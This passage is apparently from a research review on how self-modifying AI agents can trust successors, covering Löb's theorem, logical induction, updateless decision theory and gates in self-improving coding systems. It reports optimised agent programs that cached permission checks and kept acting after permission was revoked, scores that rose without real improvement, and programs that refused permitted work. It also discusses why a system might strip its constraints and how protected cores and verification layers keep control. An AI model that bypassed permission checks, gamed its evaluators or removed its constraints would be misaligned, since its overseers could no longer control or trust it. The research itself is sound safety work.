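Weaver starts with a system S that contains arithmetic, then adds axioms for assertibility (■) and one more axiom stating that all the others are assertible. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and each inference preserves assertibility. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. If S is sound, the enlarged system proves no false statement of arithmetic, nor does it prove that any such statement is assertible. The consistency of S is not enough to guarantee this. For example,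 arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent is a consistent system, but if S is that system, the enlarged system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

An agent can use this if its rule for acting also changes. Under Weaver's "box rule", if φ permits an action, so does ■φ. The machine whose assistant reports that A₀ is provable can now act without fetching the proof, because whatever is provable is assertible. The rule also works for claims about all numbers. If the system proves that each case has a proof, it can conclude that the general claim is assertible, although it may not be able to prove the claim itself.

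The drawback is that the machine acts on something weaker than φ. People who believe S is sound will accept that, at least for arithmetic, where Weaver proved that a false statement can't be assertible. For claims about a warehouse, the axioms describing the warehouse would also have to be true.

None of this lets a machine hand over control, because it must then approve every judgement its successor might make. For this harder case, Weaver gives each agent's requirement a different number of assertibility signs. The goal G becomes ■…■G, with κ₁ signs for agent 1, κ₂ for agent 2 and so on, and axioms set κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on without end. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, but any finite set of the equations can be satisfied, so they cause no contradiction. Agent 1 knows that agent 2 will act only after proving that its action gives G with κ₂ signs. Whatever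 is provable is assertible, which adds one sign, so agent 1 can conclude G with κ₁ signs, as it requires.

All the agents use the same system. But agent 1 must also be able to prove that agent 2 will act in some way, and to guarantee this Weaver suggests counting a failed exhaustive search as an acceptable outcome. He assumes, without proof, that his theorems still hold once the κ symbols are added, and calls the method "admittedly nonstandard". The derivation puts no restriction on G, so it doesn't seem to prevent the agents from passing a task on for ever. Weaver thinks there is probably no standard solution unless someone states the problem differently.

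### Giving up a condition of the theorem

Löb's theorem requires self-referring sentences, necessitation, distribution and axiom 4, under which an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* keeps the first three and drops axiom 4. In its logics, knowledge is true, the agent believes whatever it knows, and its beliefs never contradict each other. A further axiom allows the agent to believe φ only if it does not believe that it doesn't know φ. The paper avoids the stronger requirement that the agent believe it knows φ, because that would bring axiom 4 back for beliefs. A second, weaker logic requires only that the agent not know that it doesn't know φ.

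For knowledge, dropping axiom 4 is not enough. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a shorter argument in 1960, the knower paradox, that doesn't use it:

1. Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know ψ".
2. If the agent knew ψ, ψ would be true, because knowledge is true, and so the agent would not know ψ. Therefore it does not know ψ.
3. This is what ψ expresses, so the logic has proved ψ.
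4. By necessitation, the agent knows whatever the logic proves. So it knows ψ, which contradicts step 2.

The paper's two logics keep both the rule of necessitation and the principle that whatever is known is true, and the paper requires that agents be able to reason about self-referring sentences. Together, these assumptions produce the contradiction. The argument doesn't apply to belief, because a belief needn't be true, but an agent that has beliefs instead of knowledge has no guarantee that it can rely on its own conclusions.

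In any case, an agent that acts on formal proofs can't give up axiom 4, because for provability the axiom is a theorem of any system with enough arithmetic rather than an assumption about the agent's psychology.

An agent could instead use a system with less arithmetic. Bak objects in *On the Löbian obstacle* that MIRI gave no reason for considering only systems at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. He proposes agents that all trust a single consistent system, chosen from those in which every computation provably ends, such as several typed programming languages. He wants the system to be practical for everyday programming and able to prove its own consistency, though he isn't sure the second is necessary.

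The logician Dan Willard constructed several systems that prove their own consistency. They avoid Gödel's theorem because they cannot prove that multiplying two numbers always gives a result. This limitation makes it hard to meet Bak's demand for practicality, since a successor's planner will presumably contain multiplications, and proofs about it would need basic facts that such a system lacks. If a system can prove the ordinary facts about addition and multiplication, Gödel's theorem applies to it again, even if all its computations end. Agents also cannot just trust one system because it is in fact consistent, since a parent has to prove that its child's actions are safe, and the proof has to use that consistency.

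### Why a limit on proof length does not help

Real agents have limited memory, so a parent might try to trust only proofs below a certain length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied proofs of this kind. He writes □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit that grows with k, fast enough to satisfy a condition explained below. If a system proves that, for every k,

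□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The proof follows that of Löb's theorem, with a count of the characters used at each step. Joining two proofs adds a fixed number of characters. Applying a general theorem to a particular k adds little more than the length of k written out, which is about its number of digits. A number with a hundred decimal digits has about 333 binary digits. Checking an existing proof inside the system also adds length, but Critch expects the increase to be roughly proportional to the proof's length for practical theorem provers. The limit f(k) therefore only has to grow faster than the number of digits in k. For k above the threshold, the self-referring argument fits within the limit.

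Critch's theorem implies that no parent can have a single proof, covering every k, that everything its child proves within k characters is true. If a parent had such a proof, applying the theorem with 0 = 1 as p(k) and k as the limit would give a proof of 0 = 1.

If the limit is a fixed number N, the parent can get round the obstacle. There are finitely many texts of at most N characters, so in principle it can check them all and confirm that none is a proof of 0 = 1. This is infeasible even for modest N. Shorter arguments exist, but Pavel Pudlák showed that a system's proof that it has no contradiction within N characters can't be much shorter than N itself. The work needed to trust a child therefore grows with the length of the proofs the child may use, and a more capable successor will presumably need longer ones.

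Critch uses his theorem to show that programs can trust each other in some cases. Two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each program can read the other's code, and cooperates if it finds a proof within its limit that the other will cooperate. Otherwise it defects. If the limit is large enough, both programs find the proof and cooperate. They don't have to be identical, and neither ever cooperates with a program that defects against it. The result is unexpected because each program seems to need the other to decide first. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked either predicted that both programs would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

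The infinite sequence of agents that can each quit, explode or continue does well for the same reason. Each of these results depends on the particular claim the agents make about one another, so none of them gives an agent general confidence in whatever its successor proves.

### A part that never changes

The simplest answer is to make part of the agent permanent. Weaver's first suggestion for self-modifying machines is that the second agent only searches for proofs and reports them, while the first agent keeps control of all actions. In a machine that rewrites itself, this limits which parts of its code it may change. The warehouse robot's permanent core would contain the goal, the formal system, the proof checker and the code that drives the wheels. The robot could change its planner and proof searcher at any time.

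This works only if changes outside the core don't need a proof that they serve the goal, because proving this for a new searcher would require the soundness schema again. A bad searcher may waste time, but it can't move the wheels until it produces a proof that passes the check. The core's builders chose its formal system, and they can believe that it is sound even though the robot can't prove it.

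They also have to get it right, because the robot can't correct an error in its core or adopt better axioms when its surroundings change. A searcher outside the core chooses which of the permitted actions the robot takes. If the goal mentions strikes but not blocked fire exits, the core won't stop the searcher from choosing plans that block the exits.

Improvements also never reach the core, so it keeps checking proofs at its original speed unless it adopts something like the box rule and accepts a short proof that a longer proof exists. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to avoid this kind of restriction.

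Delegation also remains a problem. Building another robot with an identical core is an outward action, so the first robot's core must approve it, which brings back the Löbian obstacle. A robot with a permanent core can therefore improve its own planning for years but still need human approval to put an independent copy of itself in charge of the next warehouse.

Some alignment researchers accept these drawbacks. They argue that the parts below a fixed top level can still become very capable, and that it may be easier to show where such a system will end up than to show this for a system that can change everything. Amin's small proof checker outside the changeable code is a similar arrangement, as is a verifier that stays outside the AI altogether. If Christiano is right that only tens of changes matter, people could replace the fixed top level themselves from time to time.

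Researchers who still work on tiling reply that a system which would remove its constraints if it could is in effect its makers' opponent, and the makers must never give it the chance. These researchers want constraints that the system would keep by choice, even if nobody plans to let it rewrite itself. They also doubt that the makers of a learned system, who don't fully understand how it works, can rule out that some part of it has its own aims about self-improvement. A core that controls every outward action would limit what such a part could do, as long as the core's list of outward actions is complete.

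## Trusting a successor by probability instead of proof

Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. An agent might escape that limit if it only has to consider its successor probably reliable, because probability, unlike proof, leaves room for small errors. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász gave this idea a mathematical form in the spring of 2013, and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built on their work a month later.

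### A theory that assigns probabilities to its own statements

Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds for exactly the true sentences. With such a formula, one could write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it wasn't. Christiano came to a week-long MIRI workshop with the idea that a language might still contain its own probability function. The participants spent the week showing that version after version failed. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that seemed to work. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

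The function P gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1, including sentences about P itself. It has to satisfy a reflection principle for all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

P therefore gives 100 per cent to any true statement that places one of its own values strictly between two bounds, however close the bounds are, but not always to a true statement of the exact value. Let X again be the sentence "P gives this sentence less than 50 per cent". If P(X) were 40 per cent, P would give 100 per cent to the statement that P(X) is below 50 per cent. That statement is X, so P(X) would have to be 100 per cent, which is a contradiction. If P(X) were 60 per cent, P would give 100 per cent to the statement that P(X) is above 50 per cent, so P(X) would have to be 0, which is also a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out every value except 50 per cent.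 At that value, P gives 100 per cent to the statement that P(X) lies between 49.999 and 50.001 per cent, and 50 per cent to the statement that P(X) is below 50 per cent.

A fixed-point theorem shows that such a P exists, but the proof gives no way to compute it. The post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* says that every such P gives all its probability to non-standard models, versions of arithmetic with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. For example, P gives probability 1 to P(X) being within 1/n of a half, for every n, yet it gives a 50 per cent chance to P(X) being strictly below a half. The difference would then have to be smaller than every 1/n without being zero, which is impossible for ordinary numbers. An agent with these beliefs could be confident that the parcel will arrive some day because it expects the parcel at a step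 that no clock ever reaches.

Christiano and others later hoped to give the reflection principle itself, stated inside the theory, a probability above zero. The agent could then gain trust in its own reasoning by conditioning on the principle repeatedly. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that one form of this plan fails. P can be certain of the reflection principle for each sentence separately, but it must give probability zero to the general statement that its probabilities are coherent and obey an inner version of the principle. Weaver had already found the same gap between individual cases and the general statement for proofs.

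### Where Löb's argument breaks down

Armstrong went through the proof of Löb's theorem with "φ is provable" replaced by "φ has a probability of at least 80 per cent", or some other threshold. Necessitation and distribution carry over with small allowances for error. Axiom 4, which lets a system prove that it has proved something, needs an extra allowance. If P gives φ a probability of 90 per cent, P is certain that it gives φ more than 89.9 per cent, but not that it gives φ at least 90 per cent.

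This is enough to stop the proof. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has a probability of at least 90 per cent, then φ". The steps of Löb's proof now yield φ only if L has a probability of at least, say, 91 per cent. To prove L, the system would also have to derive φ when that probability is between 90 and 91 per cent. One can make this range as narrow as one likes but cannot remove it.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample, so no other proof could make the theorem hold for probabilities. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false and that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 or very nearly. It can therefore prove that 0 = 1 has a probability below 80 per cent. This lets it prove the statement "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 80 per cent, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would also prove 0 = 1,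 which it doesn't. The same argument doesn't work for provability, because a proof system can't rule out that it proves both a statement and its negation.

This removed the impossibility argument but did not supply an agent that approves its successors. Armstrong concluded that two identical reasoners could trust each other up to an arbitrarily small error, but only if someone found a computable P. One critic thought this whole line of work overrated, since people predict their own future behaviour well enough despite Löb's theorem. But MIRI wanted a guarantee, which people's predictions about themselves don't provide.

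### Logical induction

A computable method appeared in 2016 in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues). Its algorithm assigns probabilities to all statements of a formal language and revises them day by day. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about arithmetic. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be equally sure of both. A person who hasn't calculated the digit would give a 7 a probability of 10 per cent.

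The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and a price of 50 cents means the reasoner will buy or sell shares in φ at 50 cents. A theorem prover runs in the background and slowly adds proved statements to a list. A trader is a program that sees the day's prices and places orders, which must vary continuously with the prices. Its holdings have a range of possible values, depending on how the unproved statements turn out. The trader exploits the market if the highest possible value grows without limit over time while the lowest stays above some fixed floor. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, where a polynomial-time trader is one whose number of steps on day n is bounded by a fixed power of n.

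For the program that returns n² + n, a market might offer shares on day n in "the output for input n is even" at 50 cents. A trader who buys one every day will eventually hold many shares that the theorem prover shows to be worth a dollar each. The market can avoid this exploitation only if its prices rise towards a dollar before the prover has run the program on those inputs. The altered program adds n divided by 1,000, rounded down, so its outputs are even for a thousand inputs, odd for the next thousand, and so on. The prices must come to match that pattern too, because a simple trader can spot it.

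The same argument gives most of the algorithm's properties. Prices settle in the long run, since a price that kept swinging would reward a trader who bought low and sold high. Each possible value of a late digit of π gets a probability of about 10 per cent if no efficient method predicts the digit. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve requirements that philosophers and logicians had proposed for such reasoners. They designed the algorithm to meet two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and the other ten followed.

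One of the ten is self-trust, the requirement that a reasoner expect its later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones. Roughly, conditional on the price of φ being above p on some later day, today's market prices φ at p or more, with an error that shrinks to zero over time. This resembles the soundness schema, but replaces "if φ is provable, then φ" with "if my later self is 90 per cent sure of φ, then I should be about 90 per cent sure of φ". A trader who deferred to the market's later prices could easily profit from a market that didn't.

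### Why this did not produce a tiling theorem

This kind of self-trust concerns beliefs, but a parent has to trust its successor's decisions. To choose between two aisles, the warehouse robot must estimate what would happen in each, including the one it won't take. Shares that pay out only if the robot takes a given aisle become meaningless when it doesn't, so no trader can exploit a bad price for them. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm is not a decision-making algorithm. They add that it uses its resources inefficiently and that its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

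A long-run guarantee is also of limited use to an agent that has to decide today whether to replace itself. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, and a rewrite made at that stage may be irreversible.

Two posts from 2018, one titled *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*, describe attempts at a tiling result on this basis. A colleague of Abram Demski's obtained a limited result. In 2023 Demski and Martín Soto added conditions to logical induction so that an agent could use it with the decision theory described below, but the resulting agent was not very good, and the work did not produce a tiling theorem.

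### Updateless decision theory

Demski and colleagues therefore set aside the problem of limited computation at first. In *Understanding Trust*, they assume an agent with well-behaved probabilities and ask when it would want to change itself. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. A property tiles if earlier selves trust later ones. They call their results "mathematical sketches".

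The usual decision theories fail this test. Suppose a being called Omega, which predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks for $10. On tails it pays $100 to anyone who would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). But an agent that updates on seeing heads can only lose by paying, so it refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays.

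Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this incentive. The agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face, using its prior probabilities p instead of updated ones. A policy π assigns an action to each possible observation o, and π* is the policy the agent actually follows. In the first version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each action separately:

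π*(o) = the action a that maximises E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

Here u is the utility and E_p its average under the prior. In UDT 1.1 the agent chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = the policy π that maximises E_p(u | π* = π)

Dai changed the rule because choices made separately can combine badly. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. Two greens earn $10, two reds $5, and a mixture nothing. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks its other self will press red with probability q, pressing red is worth $5q and pressing green $10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above two-thirds. It may therefore press red both times and earn only $5. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies covering both presses and presses green twice.

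### Two simple theorems

To compare agents that modify themselves with agents that don't, Demski and colleagues pair every self-modifying action with a harmless action that looks the same from outside. For example, if a robot can rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, the harmless counterpart is pretending to solder. The effective policy, eff(π), replaces each self-modification in π with its counterpart, then behaves as the modified agent would have. Its outward behaviour is the same as π's, but it never modifies itself.

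The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes policy fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Without such an assumption, the environment could give lower utility to agents that leave themselves unchanged. Under policy fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. For any such policy π, eff(π) produces the same behaviour and so has the same expected utility, and the agent can follow it without changing its own code.

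The result is nearly trivial, as its authors recognise, because one calculation fixes the agent's response to everything it might ever see. The agent never has to trust a later decision it can't predict, so the Vingean principle plays no part. The calculation is also infeasible, since 20 possible observations with three actions for each already give about 3.5 billion policies.

UDT 1.0 comes closer to a real successor problem, since the agent makes each choice without knowing how it will make the others. The second theorem assumes policy fairness and policy coordination. Policy coordination means that if some policy is at least as good overall as π*, the agent also judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as the one π* prescribes. The button game violates policy coordination for an agent stuck on red, because two greens are better overall but a single green looks worse.

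The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent, on observing o, strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one.
2. By policy fairness, eff(π*) is worth as much as π*.
3. By policy coordination, the agent then judges the action that eff(π*) prescribes at o to be at least as good as the self-modifying one.
4. But eff(π*) contains only ordinary actions, which contradicts step 1.

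Demski and colleagues criticize their own theorem for relying almost entirely on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because it is assumed to believe that its separate decisions fit together well, not because of anything it knows about how it makes them.

Both theorems rule out only a strict preference for a change, so an agent that considers a change neutral may still make it, as Schmidhuber's machine may under the relaxed target theorem. The agent also judges everything by its own prior, so its approval means little if that prior is bad.

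### Faith in joint argmax

In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule, and the assumptions are narrower. Each self-modification may fix only one future choice and may not force any further modification. Under a more detailed fairness condition, fixing a future choice is worth the same as performing the harmless twin and making that choice anyway.

Suppose that in the morning the warehouse robot can solder in the instruction "take the left aisle this afternoon". It can show that it has no reason to:

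1. Soldering in "left" is worth the same as pretending to solder and then taking the left aisle anyway.
2. That combination is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and an afternoon action.
3. The best combination is worth no more than the best morning action followed by whatever afternoon action a search for the best combination would select. This is the assumption called faith in joint argmax ("argmax" means the option with the highest value).
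4. The search would select the same afternoon action as the robot's own decision rule. This is action coordination.
5. The robot already knows that it will follow its decision rule, so adding this as a condition changes nothing. What remains is the ordinary value of the best morning action.

The robot doesn't need to know which aisle it will take, only that its rule will choose it, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle. But step 3 needs a strong assumption. Suppose that in the morning the left aisle looks worth 8 and the right aisle 6, and the robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its afternoon calculation will wrongly favour the right. Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8, so soldering in "left", which is worth 8, looks better. Faith in joint argmax rules out such doubts. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move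 will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

This is a serious weakness, since doubt about one's later calculations is a main reason for wanting to fix a choice in advance. The theorem shows that a reasoner with no such doubts won't restrict its own later choices. The authors expect that the limit on self-modifications can be relaxed considerably but not removed. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

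They have only conjectures about agents with limited computation. They want such an agent to benefit from thinking longer, as a gambler benefits from seeing a few practice tosses of a biased coin. In a version of Omega's game where Omega takes the same practice tosses into account, the agent should pay when it puts the chance of heads below 10/11, however poor its first guess about the coin was. In logical induction, the reasoner's own changing beliefs play the role of the practice tosses, and a sentence that lists them all is longer than any sentence it has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modification that deals with this size problem, but other problems remain.

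### Approximate knowledge of future choices

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens the assumption of faith in joint argmax by allowing an error ε, which is 0.2 in the example. The robot's estimate for an open choice may fall short of the best combination by up to ε. The proof uses the assumption only once and the later steps are exact, so the error does not grow, and the robot's preference for soldering is at most ε.

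To make the error shrink, the paper uses a learning agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023. Each hypothesis recommends an action and gives the reward to expect from it, and the agent keeps testing whether it gets those rewards. Under several further assumptions, the average error over all rounds so far tends to zero, and so does the agent's average preference for modifying itself.

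An average error that tends to zero still allows infinitely many errors. If the agent made a full-sized error in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, it would make seven in the first million rounds and would never stop making them, but the average would still tend to zero. This hardly matters for choices that recur, such as which aisle to take. But if one of the errors leads the agent to change itself permanently, the later rounds may not take place as the theorem assumes.

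The main version of the result also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation is not evidence about its choice in another. The paper offers two ways to avoid this assumption. The agent can restrict itself to situations that pass a check it can run on its own estimates, but it may then miss the best policy overall. Or it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. It never has to try an irreversible self-modification, because fairness lets it learn its value from the harmless twin, but it would still have to try ordinary actions that, in a warehouse, injure people.

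The parent and successor in *Tiling Without Omniscience* always use the same probabilities. The paper leaves open what happens if the successor reasons with its own, as when one robot builds another.

Christiano pursued a related idea at the Alignment Research Center, where in 2022 he, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic estimators. These algorithms estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments that fall short of proof, and revise the estimate as they receive more arguments. Self-trust for such an estimator would mean that it doesn't expect new arguments to push its estimate in any particular direction.

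### The programme after MIRI

By 2024 MIRI had moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication. GreaterWrong lists Demski's post *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* under August 2024. In November he wrote that, of the people who had worked on tiling, he knew of nobody else who still did. He accepted donations from the public and looked for volunteers through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme that asked for ten hours a week from January to April 2025. He gave lectures on tiling agents in January 2025, and *Understanding Trust* is dated 11 March. In May, James Payor posted *Working through a small tiling result*.

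Demski and colleagues think tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they can offer much practical advice. Demski has lost interest in getting around Löb's theorem within logic, because he expects results about probability to be strong enough and their solutions to look less suspicious. He still thinks reasoning like Löb's may help explain how agents cooperate. He now wants researchers to prove safety properties of the whole system, including that it will keep those properties, instead of having the agent prove that each of its actions is safe. Researchers would then check what happens when the proof's assumptions are not quite true.

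## Tests, statistical certificates and proofs as gates in working systems

Several groups have built systems that rewrite their own code with the help of language models. Each has a gate that takes the current agent and a proposed replacement and decides in finite time whether to switch. A gate can fail by accepting a useless or harmful change, or by rejecting an improvement. Amin separates the gate from the proposer, which may be a person, a language model or a search program. The proposer does not have to be reliable if the gate is. The systems differ mainly in the evidence their gates require.

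### Benchmark scores in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped Schmidhuber's proof requirement because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new tool for running tests, for example, may help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program built around a language model. The model itself never changes. The program gives it one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round goes like this:

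1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement to the parent's program.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks from a benchmark. Agents that do well get more tasks, up to 200.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

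This is a lenient gate, and the scores matter mainly when the system picks parents. An agent with score s and c children has a weight of σ(10(s − 0.5))/(1 + c), where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth, if neither has children. Once the better agent has had ten children, the two are about equally likely. The archive therefore keeps weak agents available as parents. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a gate that required a higher score at every step would have rejected them.

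After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real Python projects, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agents could edit chosen lines instead of whole files, and made several attempts at a task before choosing one. The gains carried over to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent 59.5 per cent. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored twice as high as the first agent on Polyglot.

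Zhang and colleagues ran two further versions, each with one part missing. In one, the first agent made all the changes to its descendants, and the best SWE-bench score was 39 per cent. The other kept no archive, so each new working agent replaced the last, and the best score was 23 per cent. They concluded that self-improvement and the archive are both essential.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined the published logs and found less support for the first conclusion. In the 145 changes that could be checked, the new agent solved the failed task that had prompted the change 12 times, compared with about 16 expected by chance. A typical change on SWE-bench repaired about seven tasks and broke about six. The paper also simulated the runs on the assumption that the average change has no effect, so that any progress comes from keeping the lucky ones. The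 best simulated score was typically 51 per cent with the full system, 44 per cent with the fixed editor and 24 per cent without the archive, close to the real results. The simulated scores ranged from 37 to 65 per cent for the full system and from 31 to 59 per cent for the fixed editor. Since each version had only one real run per benchmark, the difference between the full system's 50 per cent and the fixed editor's 39 per cent could be luck, but the archive's contribution is much clearer.

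This suggests that the gains came more from choosing among many variants than from agents becoming better at improving themselves. The final agent is no worse for that, since its results with other models and tasks are real. But if so, measurement is the critical part of the system, and a score can rise without the intended improvement, as happened with some agents in a side experiment on reducing hallucinations in language models.

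A benchmark score also describes only the agent that took the test, while Schmidhuber's target theorem includes the value of all later rewrites. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is meant to reduce this difference. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search by the productivity of an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants), so an agent with a poor score can still be a good parent. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This may keep the tests challenging, but a rising score no longer has a fixed meaning.

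### When old test results keep an unsafe program running

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied whether an agent that passed every safety test stays safe as it changes. Their agents had to check permission before each protected action, and language models repeatedly rewrote the agents' code to make it more efficient. One natural optimisation is to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the user's access token changes. This passes all the initial tests. The researchers then added a rule that permission could also depend on a grant held elsewhere. If someone revoked that grant, the token stayed the same, so the optimised program kept acting without permission.

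Under the new rule, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised were unsafe, although all had passed full testing. The original program, which checked permission every time, remained correct. The programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had optimised tended instead to fail by refusing permitted work.

New tests exposed the failures but did not always stop the unsafe programs from running. A further experiment with 48 runs used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own procedures for choosing parents and updating the archive. When the system ranked programs by their old scores, it kept an unsafe program in 22 runs, even though each of those archives contained a correct one. Rerunning the tests on the whole archive and ranking by the new scores removed every failure that the original tests could detect. After further editing, separately written tests still found unsafe programs in 3 of the 48 runs.

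Another failure came from the rule, used in many systems, of keeping the present program when no candidate passes. In 14 cases, the present program and both proposed repairs had failed the tests, and this rule left the unsafe program running every time. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14. That works only while the original is still correct under the current rules, so Zhang and colleagues recommend testing the fallback as well, and pausing if nothing passes. In their main experiment, systems that followed such rules ended with fully correct programs and still saved over 43 per cent of running costs, not counting the cost of testing.

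The program would have needed rechecking even if it had been proved safe. A proof that the stored permission was safe would need an axiom that permissions change only when the token does, which was true when the programmers wrote the optimisation but later became false. A gate that examines only new proposals would miss this, whether it used tests or proofs, because the program that became unsafe was already in use.

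### An error budget for unlimited changes

Even when conditions stay the same, a system that tests many candidates will sometimes accept a bad one by chance, and the probability that it has accepted at least one grows with each test. This compounding-error problem led MIRI to ask for proofs.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead set a limit δ on the total risk over the system's whole life and divide it among the attempts. In the original version, attempt number k gets the share

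α_k = 6δ/(π²k²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, so the shares add up to δ even if the attempts never end. With a total risk of 5 per cent, the budget looks like this:

| Attempt | Share of the risk | Total used so far | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 3.04% | 16 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 3.80% | 22 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 4.14% | 26 |
| 4 | 0.19% | 4.33% | 29 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 4.71% | 37 |
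| 100 | 0.0003% | 4.97% | 57 |

The last column depends on the kind of test. Wu and colleagues describe one that works like a bet. The system starts with £1 and gives the present agent and the candidate the same randomly chosen tasks. Before each task, it stakes, say, a quarter of its money on the candidate. If only the candidate succeeds, the money grows by a quarter. If only the present agent succeeds, the money shrinks by a quarter. Otherwise it stays the same.

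When the candidate is no better, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α pounds is at most α. Steinhardt proposed using this same fact about gamblers for self-modifying AI. At the first attempt, the system accepts the candidate if the money reaches about £33, which takes 16 wins in a row, or more wins if there are losses. The test is "anytime-valid", so the system may check the result after every task and stop as soon as it is good enough.

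Whatever happened in earlier attempts, attempt k wrongly accepts a candidate with probability at most α_k. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the chance that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5 per cent. This holds even if errors at different attempts are not independent.

This holds only if the system fixes the candidate, the scoring rule and the share of the budget before it sees the new test results. Failed attempts use up their shares too, and restarting the program must not reset the count. Candidates must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues call these parts the protected verification layer, which resembles the permanent core that Weaver suggested for proof-based machines.

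In one experiment, a system adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method over 40 rounds in each of 2,000 runs. A gate that relied on eight quick tests accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of the runs. The statistical gate accepted none, and its final settings solved 77.7 per cent of the tasks instead of 75.8, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate, which tested each candidate at the 5 per cent level with no overall error budget, also made no errors and did slightly better with fewer evaluations. In simulations with artificial tasks, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from between 3 and 4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the system missed more useful changes. These results support confirming changes on new data more strongly than they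 support using the budget.

The gate has also worked on a small but real training problem, in which Wu and colleagues let the system try different learning rates for an image classifier. The gate accepted one new version after 25,000 paired tests, in which accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The next candidate scored 0.4 points higher during development but was no better than the version in use in the confirmation test, so the gate rejected it.

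### What the certificate costs and leaves out

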